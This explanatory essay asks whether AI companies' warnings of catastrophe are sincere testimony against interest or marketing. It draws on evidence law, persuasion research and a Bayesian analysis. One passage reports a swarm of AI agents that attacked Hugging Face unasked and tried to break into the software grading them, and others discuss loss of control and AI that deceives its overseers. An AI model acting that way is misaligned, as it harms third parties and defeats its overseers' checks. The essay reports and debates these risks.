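# AI companies' warnings of catastrophe: testimony against interest or criti-hype?

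## What AI companies have warned of, and what is disputed about it

A handful of companies build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of all three have publicly endorsed the claim that AI carries a risk of human extinction. This is unusual for a seller, since manufacturers of cars or medicines mostly discuss their products' dangers when a regulator or a court makes them. The AI executives have volunteered their warnings in open letters, essays and interviews while continuing to build and sell the models.

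Readers have disagreed from the start about whether this makes the warnings more or less believable. A "warning" here means a public statement that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A "developer" is a company that builds the most capable models and earns money from them, or a person who leads or works for one.

### The extinction statement of 2023

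The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the best-known warning on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for reducing the danger of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", like the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the statement was signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google. The leaders of Meta, which also builds AI models, did not sign. The academics who signed included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Hinton had left Google earlier that year to speak freely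 about the dangers. Other scientists who signed still worked for AI developers, including Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had helped build every version of its GPT models.

The sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability or date, does not say how AI would kill people, and does not call for anyone to stop doing anything. The organisers kept it short on purpose. They explain in the preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern.

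An open letter from March 2023 had asked for more: a voluntary six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Elon Musk signed it, but *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) noted that executives of the major AI companies did not. So the heads of the largest developers signed the later statement, which asked nothing in particular of them, but not the letter, which would have interrupted their work. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that the danger was serious and a pause useless. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because people could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time.

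Critics immediately brought up motives. The Los Angeles Times report cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the publicity might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. It also cited the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, complained in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) that the same people would never sign a document about the harms their companies were already causing.

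Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the statement as a "coming out" and said that many people in the field expressed these concerns in private. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement a form of bluffing, but he did not think the signatories were lying, and he told Popular Science that most of them meant well.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Later warnings have been longer and more specific. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a real risk that AI will advance faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools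 for slowing the field if that becomes necessary.

Amodei took up their phrase on 12 September, a few days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning of his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, and gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and thinks the process could outrun people's ability to control the results if left unchecked.

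The other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the software grading their performance. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that in six to twelve months, a more skilled swarm with the same disposition could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

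He proposes three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models and its training methods. Anthropic committed itself to this step in the essay.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need help from governments.
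3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The third step is mostly about China. According to the summary of the essay in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. He does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to press ahead.

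Only the first step binds Anthropic regardless of what others do. The slowdown depends on rivals and governments, and Amodei presents it as something developers could carry out together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that offers to slow down if its competitors do the same is offering much less than one that slows down alone, which makes the essay weaker testimony against interest. But someone who sincerely feared a race would also ask for a joint slowdown, since stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to somebody else, so readers can't tell from the proposal's wording whether the fear is sincere.

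Amodei's competitors responded warmly. Musk, who leads the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to settle, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported. They agreed with the general idea and, in Altman's case, with the first step, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. It also notes that Anthropic had by then confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a sale of its shares.

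President Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which the country already had, and that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Scribner (2026) counted this as his third such rebuff in three days, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, replied that Altman and Amodei could control the pace without any regulatory framework. Vice President JD Vance found it strange that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them and said that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry also disliked the call and spoke of fear-mongering.

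Amodei has since gone further into detail. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord with the industry had advocated similar steps. He also outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
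- pacing of the frontier in general

He continues to regard a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Extinction, misuse and lost jobs

People who argue about "AI doom" are often arguing about different predictions. Amodei lists three in one sentence of the September essay: that people will lose control of AI, that attackers will use it for hacking and biological terrorism, and that it will badly upset the economy. Critics also group them together. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* treats three warnings as one long sales pitch: Altman's talk of existential risk in 2023, Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Anthropic's alarm about the hacking skill of its model Mythos. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, likewise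 lists job losses, bioweapons and rogue AI, then points to Amodei's financial interest in being seen as the solution.

It is worth pulling these apart, because they rest on different evidence and mean different things to a customer.

In a loss of control, an AI system pursues something nobody wanted it to, and people cannot stop it. Extinction is the extreme case. The Hugging Face attack is a small example of agents doing what nobody had asked them to do, but a catastrophic loss of control is a forecast, and there are no past cases for estimating its likelihood.

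Misuse occurs when a user means harm and the system does what the user asks. This has already happened. The news outlet GZERO Media cites disclosures by Anthropic that China had used its AI to surveil Uyghurs and that military researchers had tried to use it to create bioweapons. GZERO Media takes such dangers seriously but doubts the extinction scenario. Those positions are consistent, which is easy to miss when all the warnings are judged together.

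Job losses differ from the other harms because they would come from the product working as customers want. An executive who predicts that AI will replace half of all junior office staff is also telling employers how much they could save on wages, which makes this forecast the easiest of the warnings to read as advertising. Extinction offers customers no such benefit, so a critic who reads an extinction warning as an advertisement needs a less direct explanation of its appeal.

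The dispute about warnings, as defined above, covers extinction, loss of control, and misuse that the speaker warns could cause mass death, but not forecasts of unemployment. The boundary is a bit rough. The 2023 statement mentions extinction but not how AI might cause it, and the Center for AI Safety's own list of dangers includes both AI-designed chemical weapons and AI systems that escape human control. The botnet Amodei describes might do enormous damage without killing anyone, though he presents it as a step toward something worse.

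### Why the speakers' motives matter

Most people cannot check the technical case for any of this. They would have to know how developers train models, what the tests of those models can and cannot detect, and how far the behaviour of present systems predicts that of future ones. The companies hold some of the relevant evidence internally. A layperson also cannot look up the size of the risk, which Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls "completely unquantifiable", describing the percentages that AI researchers quote as guesswork.

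Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes one listener's reaction to such a warning. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that a colleague's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". The presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." It is hard to see what else she could have said on the spot. Prospect objects that the public tends to assume that the technology's makers know best, and it cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticised how news outlets decide who counts as an expert.

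Someone in the presenter's position has to judge what the people making the argument can know, whether they are honest, and what they gain by being believed. Voters and legislators have to do the same, and they must decide what to do about AI before anyone can settle the technical questions for them.

Testimony is a statement that hearers must take on the speaker's word because they cannot check it themselves. An interest is anything the speaker stands to gain or lose by making the statement, such as money, power or reputation. Criti-hype is the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism of a technology that both draws on hype about it and adds to that hype. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for exaggerated self-criticism that an industry uses to promote its own products. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry or its largest firms shape regulation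 for their own benefit.

Amodei knows the charges, and writes that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. There are four main positions on what the warnings are worth:

- The warnings are testimony against interest, meaning that developers could expect them to be costly and would be unlikely to issue them without believing them.
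- The warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be a very powerful product.
- The warnings are a bid for rules that would suit the companies now in the lead.
- The developers' motives, whatever they are, do not settle whether the warnings are true.

Each view has had defenders in the autumn of 2026. Big Technology argues that public alarm threatens the developers with delays and lost revenue, the opposite of what marketing should do. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) treat the warnings as advertising. Suspicion about the rules also comes from the political right, as in Vance's remark and The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto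 sets motive aside and takes Amodei's worries at face value, since he thinks one can find the proposal's weak points without doubting Amodei.

Some of these positions are compatible. GZERO Media, for example, holds that AI leaders exaggerate real risks, partly out of self-interest and sometimes without realising it. But the warnings cannot both help and hurt the developers overall, and which they do is a question of fact.

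## The case that the warnings are testimony against interest

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it seems to hurt the person who makes it. If developers lose by warning of catastrophe, their warnings deserve more weight than ordinary corporate statements, which mostly flatter the company. This is the reasoning for treating the warnings as testimony against interest, and lawyers have worked it out in detail because judges have to decide which statements a jury may hear.

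### The rule in American evidence law

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers to prove that the statement is true. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor writes that the speaker might be lying, might have misperceived the events, might remember them badly, or might be misunderstood by listeners. A witness in court takes an oath and faces cross-examination, which reduces these dangers, but when a police officer repeats someone's remark from memory, nobody can cross-examine the person who made it.

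In the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* makes an exception for some self-damaging statements by people who are unavailable as witnesses. Part (b)(3) covers a statement that a reasonable person in the speaker's position "would have made only if the person believed it to be true", because it ran so strongly against the speaker's interests at the time. Those interests are money and property, legal claims against other people, and avoiding civil or criminal liability.

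O'Connor traces the exception to the common-sense idea that reasonable people, even ones who are not especially honest, tend not to incriminate themselves falsely. The principle doesn't depend on the speaker's good character, so a reader who distrusts every AI executive can still use it. Such a reader may even find it more useful, since a selfish person has few reasons to say something that hurts him unless it is true.

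In criminal cases, a court can admit a statement against interest only if corroborating circumstances clearly indicate its trustworthiness. An amendment that the North Dakota Courts date to 1 December 2024 requires judges to consider any independent evidence for or against the statement. Some courts had previously refused to do so. The committee note in the Federal Rules of Evidence gives the example of a third party who confesses to a crime. The judge should ask when and how spontaneously he confessed, what his motives were, and whether any evidence places him near the scene.

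### Which parts of a statement deserve the credit

*Williamson* concerned a confession that partly hurt and partly helped the speaker. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on a highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in his rental car. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson and that he had been told to leave them in a dumpster. When the agent began arranging a delivery under police control, Harris retracted the dumpster story and said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car. Harris later refused to testify, so the trial judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted.

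The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Six of the nine justices held that the exception covers only remarks that are themselves damaging to the speaker, not the rest of the story. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," O'Connor wrote, and she thought self-damaging truths work especially well for this. Harris gave up his only possible defence by admitting that he knew about the cocaine, but naming Williamson as the owner did him very little harm. He may have expected to gain from it, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences than its leaders.

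The justices disagreed about how much to exclude. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three others accepted the rule but would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him in the act, so a denial would hardly have helped him, and he had mixed his admissions with attempts to shift the blame. Anthony Kennedy and two others wanted a looser rule that admitted neutral remarks accompanying a damaging one but excluded self-serving remarks. They would have excluded the whole statement if the speaker had a significant motive to win favourable treatment from the authorities.

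A developer's warning can have the same mixed build as Harris's confession. Take a company that announces, "This technology could kill us, our rivals are building it too, and we are the careful ones." Carried over to this case, the three opinions would give its parts different amounts of extra credit:

| Approach | "This could kill us" | "Our rivals are building it too" | "We are the careful ones" |
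| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Connor | Yes, if it is costly in context | None | None |
| Kennedy | Yes, unless the company is seeking favours from the authorities | Yes, if it is neutral | None |
| Ginsburg | None, if the company had little to lose or the parts are too entangled | None | None |

On all three approaches, the claim to be careful needs other evidence. It may be true, but the frightening sentence beside it doesn't make it more credible. The same goes for essays such as Amodei's, which describe a danger and then present Anthropic's own commitments as part of the answer.

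Whether a company should be believed when it says "this could kill us" depends on what it loses by saying so. A company whose product already frightens people loses less by conceding the danger, much as Harris lost little by admitting to a crime that the police had just uncovered. The audience also matters. In O'Connor's example, a man says, "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment," which sounds neutral but incriminates him if it helps the police find a murder weapon. Context can also turn an admission into a boast. If a developer announces that its model finds security holes that human experts miss, the news may attract a bank even as it alarms a regulator.

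### Persuasion experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people give more credence to speakers who argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had participants read a newspaper interview with either a convicted criminal or a respected public official. The speaker wanted stricter courts in some versions and more lenient ones in others. The criminal had no success when he argued for leniency, which would have suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts.

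Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) looked more closely at what listeners infer about such a speaker. Wood (1978) describes the experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main industry threatened to pollute a river. The company could make major changes at once and risk financial trouble, or make gradual ones and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

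The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer and his audience. He had earlier ties either to industry or to environmental interests, and he spoke either to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what people would expect from his past or his audience.

Participants distrusted the predictable speeches for two reasons. When the lawyer had an environmentalist past, they thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they doubted he meant it, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

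Besides the study by Walster and her colleagues, Wood lists eight others in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and changed more minds. The effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment, a speaker who said what participants expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one they had no expectations about.

Wood also saw a possible limit that is relevant to warnings of extinction. When a speaker says something unexpected, listeners usually assume that the facts led the speaker to say it. But if they find the claim unacceptable, they may reject that explanation and conclude that the speaker is biased after all. Someone who thinks human extinction through AI is absurd will probably look for a hidden motive, however much the warning harms the developer's interests. So part of the suspicion towards developers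 may come from what they claim rather than who they are.

These experiments measured persuasion, so we can't use them to judge whether the listeners were right to change their minds. The researchers also made the speaker's interests clear. A criminal obviously benefits from lenient courts, but readers of AI warnings disagree about which statements benefit an AI company.

### Biased advisers and surprising endorsements

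Political scientists and economists have used formal models to study whether a rational listener *should* respond in this way. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) considered a decision maker who relies on imperfect advice, and assumed only that the decision maker maximises utility. He found that under certain reasonable circumstances the decision maker should prefer biased sources, even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no value of its own.

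*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the model to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Suppose a general favours military action in nearly every crisis. If he recommends an invasion, the president learns little, because the general would probably have recommended it anyway. If he advises against it, he must see serious problems with it. By the same reasoning, a developer's alarm about AI could be strong evidence, even though its enthusiasm is weak evidence.

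Newspaper endorsements allow a test on real voters. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied whether endorsements of American presidential candidates sway readers more when they go against the paper's usual leaning. Knight and Chiang (2008) had set out the model in a working paper of the same title. A newspaper receives some information about which candidate is better, and endorses the Democrat if the evidence in his favour exceeds a threshold *p*. A right-leaning paper has a high threshold. Readers know the paper's leaning but see only the endorsement, so after a Democratic endorsement they raise their estimate of the Democrat's relative quality by

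ρ × φ(*p*) / (1 − Φ(*p*)),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The factor ρ is larger when readers are more uncertain beforehand and when the paper's information is better.

The fraction grows with *p*. A left-leaning paper with *p* = −1 would endorse the Democrat about 84 per cent of the time, and that endorsement would move readers by 0.29ρ. A right-leaning paper with *p* = 1 would endorse the Democrat about 16 per cent of the time, and its endorsement would move readers by 1.53ρ, over five times as much, even if the two papers were equally well informed.

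Knight and Chiang tested this using surveys that polled hundreds of voters a day in the months before the 2000 and 2004 elections. In a sample of 32,014 people, they compared readers who answered before their newspaper's endorsement with similar readers who answered afterwards. Endorsements shifted votes towards the endorsed candidate, but those from extremely biased papers had little or no influence.

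According to estimates for 2000 reported by Brown University (2011), the New York Times' endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News' endorsement of George W. Bush each won over less than 1 per cent of readers. The Denver Post, which the researchers' model gave only a 35 per cent chance of endorsing Gore, endorsed him and won over about 3 per cent. The Chicago Sun-Times' endorsement of Bush had about the same effect but was only mildly surprising, because the model had given the paper a 58 per cent chance of endorsing Gore.

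Three per cent is a small share of readers, and the study could not show whether their new choices were better. But it supports the view that ordinary people discount predictable advice roughly as they should according to the model. They can do so because they have some idea which way their newspaper leans, whereas people dispute which way AI companies lean.

### How far a warning should move a reader

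The likelihood ratio puts a number on this reasoning. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To take account of a warning, a reader multiplies his earlier odds by the ratio:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a real danger of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that warnings hurt a developer's business, and that the developer has a 30 per cent chance of issuing one if the danger is real but only a 3 per cent chance if it is not. A warning is then ten times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one should raise the reader's odds to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53 per cent.

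Now suppose that warnings benefit the developer. It would issue one with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. The ratio falls to 1.4, so a reader who put the chance of real danger at 10 per cent should raise it to only about 13 per cent.

It may help to imagine 1,000 cases in which a company could warn of a danger, 100 of them with a real danger:

| | Warnings are costly | Warnings pay |
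| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings of a real danger (100 cases) | 30 | 70 |
| Warnings of an unreal danger (900 cases) | 27 | 450 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 30 of 57, or 53% | 70 of 520, or 13% |

The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows how often developers would warn of a danger that did not exist. Most of the difference comes from the false warnings, which rise from 27 to 450. The disagreement between people who trust the warnings and people who don't is largely about how common false warnings would be.

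In this example, a warning that benefits the developer is still weak evidence for the danger, because the ratio is above 1. The warning would be worthless as evidence only if developers were equally likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real. For it to count against the danger, they would have to be more likely to issue it when the danger was not real, for instance because they kept quiet about the real dangers they found and talked about imaginary ones.

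### From statement to belief, and from belief to fact

A warning is evidence of a danger if the speaker is sincere and has good judgement. When the warning goes against the speaker's interests, we have more reason to think he is sincere, but no more reason to trust his judgement.

The difference between being sincere and being right hardly matters in a criminal confession. Harris knew whether he was carrying cocaine, so if he was sincere he was almost certainly right. But no executive knows in that way whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Of the dangers O'Connor lists, a warning against the speaker's interest mainly reduces the danger of lying. The speaker might still have misjudged the evidence. Participants in the pollution experiment drew the same distinction when they judged the environmentalist lawyer sincere but biased.

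Suppose that developers issue a warning if and only if they believe in the danger, and that their judgement is only moderately good, so that they would believe in it with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a sincere warning is then only 2, and a reader who thought the danger 10 per cent likely should raise that estimate to about 18 per cent. If one in five of the developers who do *not* believe in the danger would issue a warning anyway, the ratio drops to about 1.5 and the estimate should rise only to about 15 per cent. Proof that every developer is sincere would therefore raise the reader's estimate by only three or four percentage points.

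In the earlier example, sincere warnings give a ratio of 10 only if developers are ten times as likely to believe in the danger when it is real as when it is not. A reader who goes from "they must mean it" to 53 per cent is therefore assuming that developers are excellent judges of the danger.

A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is arguably also evidence about his judgement. People like to believe what suits them, so someone who believes that his own product is dangerous has probably met strong evidence for it. This seems right for an employee who joined a company as an optimist and changed his mind. It is less convincing for founders who feared AI before they had companies, since their fear may have drawn them into the field.

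### The argument for the AI companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the developers' sincerity. He considers three motives suggested by cynics clearly false: advertising the product's power, distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, and getting smaller competitors banned. He argues, among other things, that independent experts are just as worried and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also argues from the companies' interests that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

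The warnings can plausibly be read as testimony against interest because they could hurt the companies that make them. A company that tells legislators its product could kill everyone is inviting them to restrict it. Cautious customers may hold off, and engineers with other offers may work on something else. Big Technology makes a similar argument about delays and lost revenue. The executives also chose to give these warnings, and a company that only wanted to seem important could have talked about curing cancer instead.

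Unlike AI companies that warn of catastrophe, tobacco and oil companies cast doubt on the harm their products did. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recounts how the executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, fearing that the government might curb smoking in response to scientific findings. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became a corporate mantra that other industries copied. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had forecast global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

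Tobacco companies' denials suggest that sellers normally expect to lose by admitting danger, since some of the companies would probably have admitted it if doing so were good for business. The case for treating AI companies' warnings as testimony against interest depends on that expectation. But a cigarette company that admitted the harm would have helped smokers who were already ill sue it. A forecast of human extinction exposes an AI developer to much less liability today because nobody has yet suffered the harm. In that respect, admitting damage that a model has already done would be closer to what the tobacco companies refused to say.

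Nuclear power is a better comparison, since its worst dangers are also rare and catastrophic. According to Kayser-Bril, the nuclear industry always played down either the risk of accidents or their magnitude. This favours the view that talk of catastrophe is bad for business. But the possibility of a meltdown doesn't make a reactor's electricity any more useful, whereas customers would pay for some of the abilities that would make an AI model dangerous.

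Kayser-Bril draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He thinks AI executives have found a new way to avoid regulation by shifting attention from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, to speculative future ones. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked than that they agreed on it in a secret meeting. He also points out that technology companies still use the tobacco method when accused of present harm. In a March 2026 lawsuit over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. So the contrast with tobacco and oil shows that AI developers behave unusually, but it doesn't by itself show whether the reason is honesty or unusual incentives.

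The cost is much clearer for some individuals. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. His sincerity is hard to doubt, but he could still be wrong to put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. His sacrifice is also no evidence that Altman or Amodei loses anything by issuing a warning.

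### Net interest

A statement can harm a speaker in one respect and still benefit them overall. The argument therefore depends on net interest, which is the speaker's gains from the statement minus their losses, across all audiences. A developer speaks to customers, investors, employees, legislators and courts at the same time, and the same warning might lose it some customers but help it recruit researchers who care about safety. Defenders of the developers tend to list the losses and critics tend to list the gains, but settling the matter requires both.

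What matters is what the speaker could expect to gain or lose when he spoke. Under the American rule, too, what matters is the speaker's interests at the time of the statement. A warning that turned out to be profitable may have looked ruinous beforehand. Trump's attacks on Amodei in September 2026 count as a downside of the essay only to the extent that Amodei could have foreseen them.

The argument also depends on whose interest the warning harms. An executive may gain fame and influence from a warning that costs his company sales, or he may own so much of the company that the two interests hardly differ. Whether a warning goes against his interest also depends on what he would otherwise have said. Signing a sentence about extinction that calls for no particular action risks less than supporting a pause, so the signature is weaker evidence of what he believes.

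Net interest affects the likelihood ratio mostly by changing how probable a warning is when the danger isn't real. If developers expect to lose heavily from a false warning, they will seldom issue one, and the probability may be as low as the 0.03 in the first example. If they expect to gain, it may be closer to 0.5. A warning is testimony against interest only if the speaker could expect a net loss across all audiences, however large the losses with some of them may be.

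## The criti-hype objection: danger as an advertisement for power

A developer who warns of catastrophe can still gain overall if enough people hear the warning as praise for the product. Discussing the 2023 extinction statement in Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said, "Doomsaying is great marketing." If he is right, the warnings benefit developers overall, and readers should treat them much like other advertising. Critics often call such warnings criti-hype, but Lee Vinsel coined the word for a different mistake made by other people.

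### Vinsel's complaint about critics

Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". He was complaining about people who criticise technology for a living, especially academics. A company claims that its product will transform society, and the critic accepts the claim and warns that the transformation will be terrible. Neither has shown that the product works, but the critic now seems to confirm independently that it is powerful.

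Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, applies the idea to software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. The software relies on a theory that everyone expresses each emotion in the same way, which modern research has repeatedly contradicted. US Senator Jeff Merkley nevertheless worried in 2021 that governments could use such software to spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma objects that this worry might lead to a ban on using the software at protests while employers went on using it to screen job applicants. It would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software works, even though the applicants are at risk because it doesn't.

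The historian David Brock calls fears like Merkley's "wishful worries". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) quotes his explanation that these are "problems that it would be nice to have", unlike the "actual agonies of the present". The fear that a government will abuse a perfect emotion reader assumes that somebody can build one.

According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel repeated the complaint in 2024, writing that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology in public but then study whatever emerging technology is getting the most hype. Few people use these technologies yet, so they can't be causing much of the harm.

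A criticism is criti-hype in Vinsel's sense if it overrates a technology and leads others to overrate it too. Whether it overrates the technology is a technical question. If emotion recognition had worked as advertised, Merkley would have been right. Someone who calls an extinction warning criti-hype therefore needs an argument about what AI can do, or will be able to, as well as one about who profits from the warning.

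### When the seller gives the warning

The word "criti-hype" was easily extended to sellers. Vice, introducing a podcast episode with Vinsel, described stories of technological ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something". In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips names Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps the most vocal proponents of the charge against AI companies. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

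Part of Vinsel's argument is lost when it is applied to AI developers themselves. He faulted critics for believing companies' publicity without checking it. A developer has run its own tests and seen results that outsiders have not. Its staff may still misread those results or believe their own publicity, but it is harder to accuse them of repeating someone else's publicity without checking it.

An academic's warning about AI helps AI companies because the academic seems to have nothing to sell. A company's own warning lacks that independence, so anyone who suspects a sales pitch can discount it, as newspaper readers discount a predictable endorsement.

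A company selling AI has a much stronger motive to exaggerate than a professor does, but that is an additional claim that needs its own evidence. The critics Vinsel describes could help sellers by accident, so his argument doesn't establish whether a company that warns of extinction is trying to raise its sales.

The effect on third parties does carry over. If AI is weaker than the warnings imply, people who believe the warnings will overrate it, whoever issued them. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. Vinsel's complaint also still applies to journalists and politicians who repeat a developer's warning without examining it.

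### How a warning could work as an advertisement

The argument that the companies profit from their warnings has three steps:

1. If AI could kill everyone, it must be extremely capable, or about to become so.
2. Investors, customers and potential recruits hear the claim about capability.
3. The danger is too remote to put them off.

The first step would fail for most products. Asbestos and cars with bad brakes are dangerous, but the danger doesn't make anyone want them more. The step is more plausible for AI because a system that could escape human control would have to plan, deceive people and break into computers better than those trying to stop it. A system with those abilities could probably also do a lot of valuable office work.

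The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* quotes a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be an AI system that can build a better version of itself without human help. Anthropic was presenting an agenda for dealing with the risks, but a forecast of such a capable system could also excite an investor.

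Some warnings imply much less power. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that researchers who study the use of AI to make biological weapons discuss language models and biological design tools, which are not all-powerful. A customer who hears that a chatbot might help a terrorist learns that it can provide some information about biology, but has little reason to expect it to transform his business.

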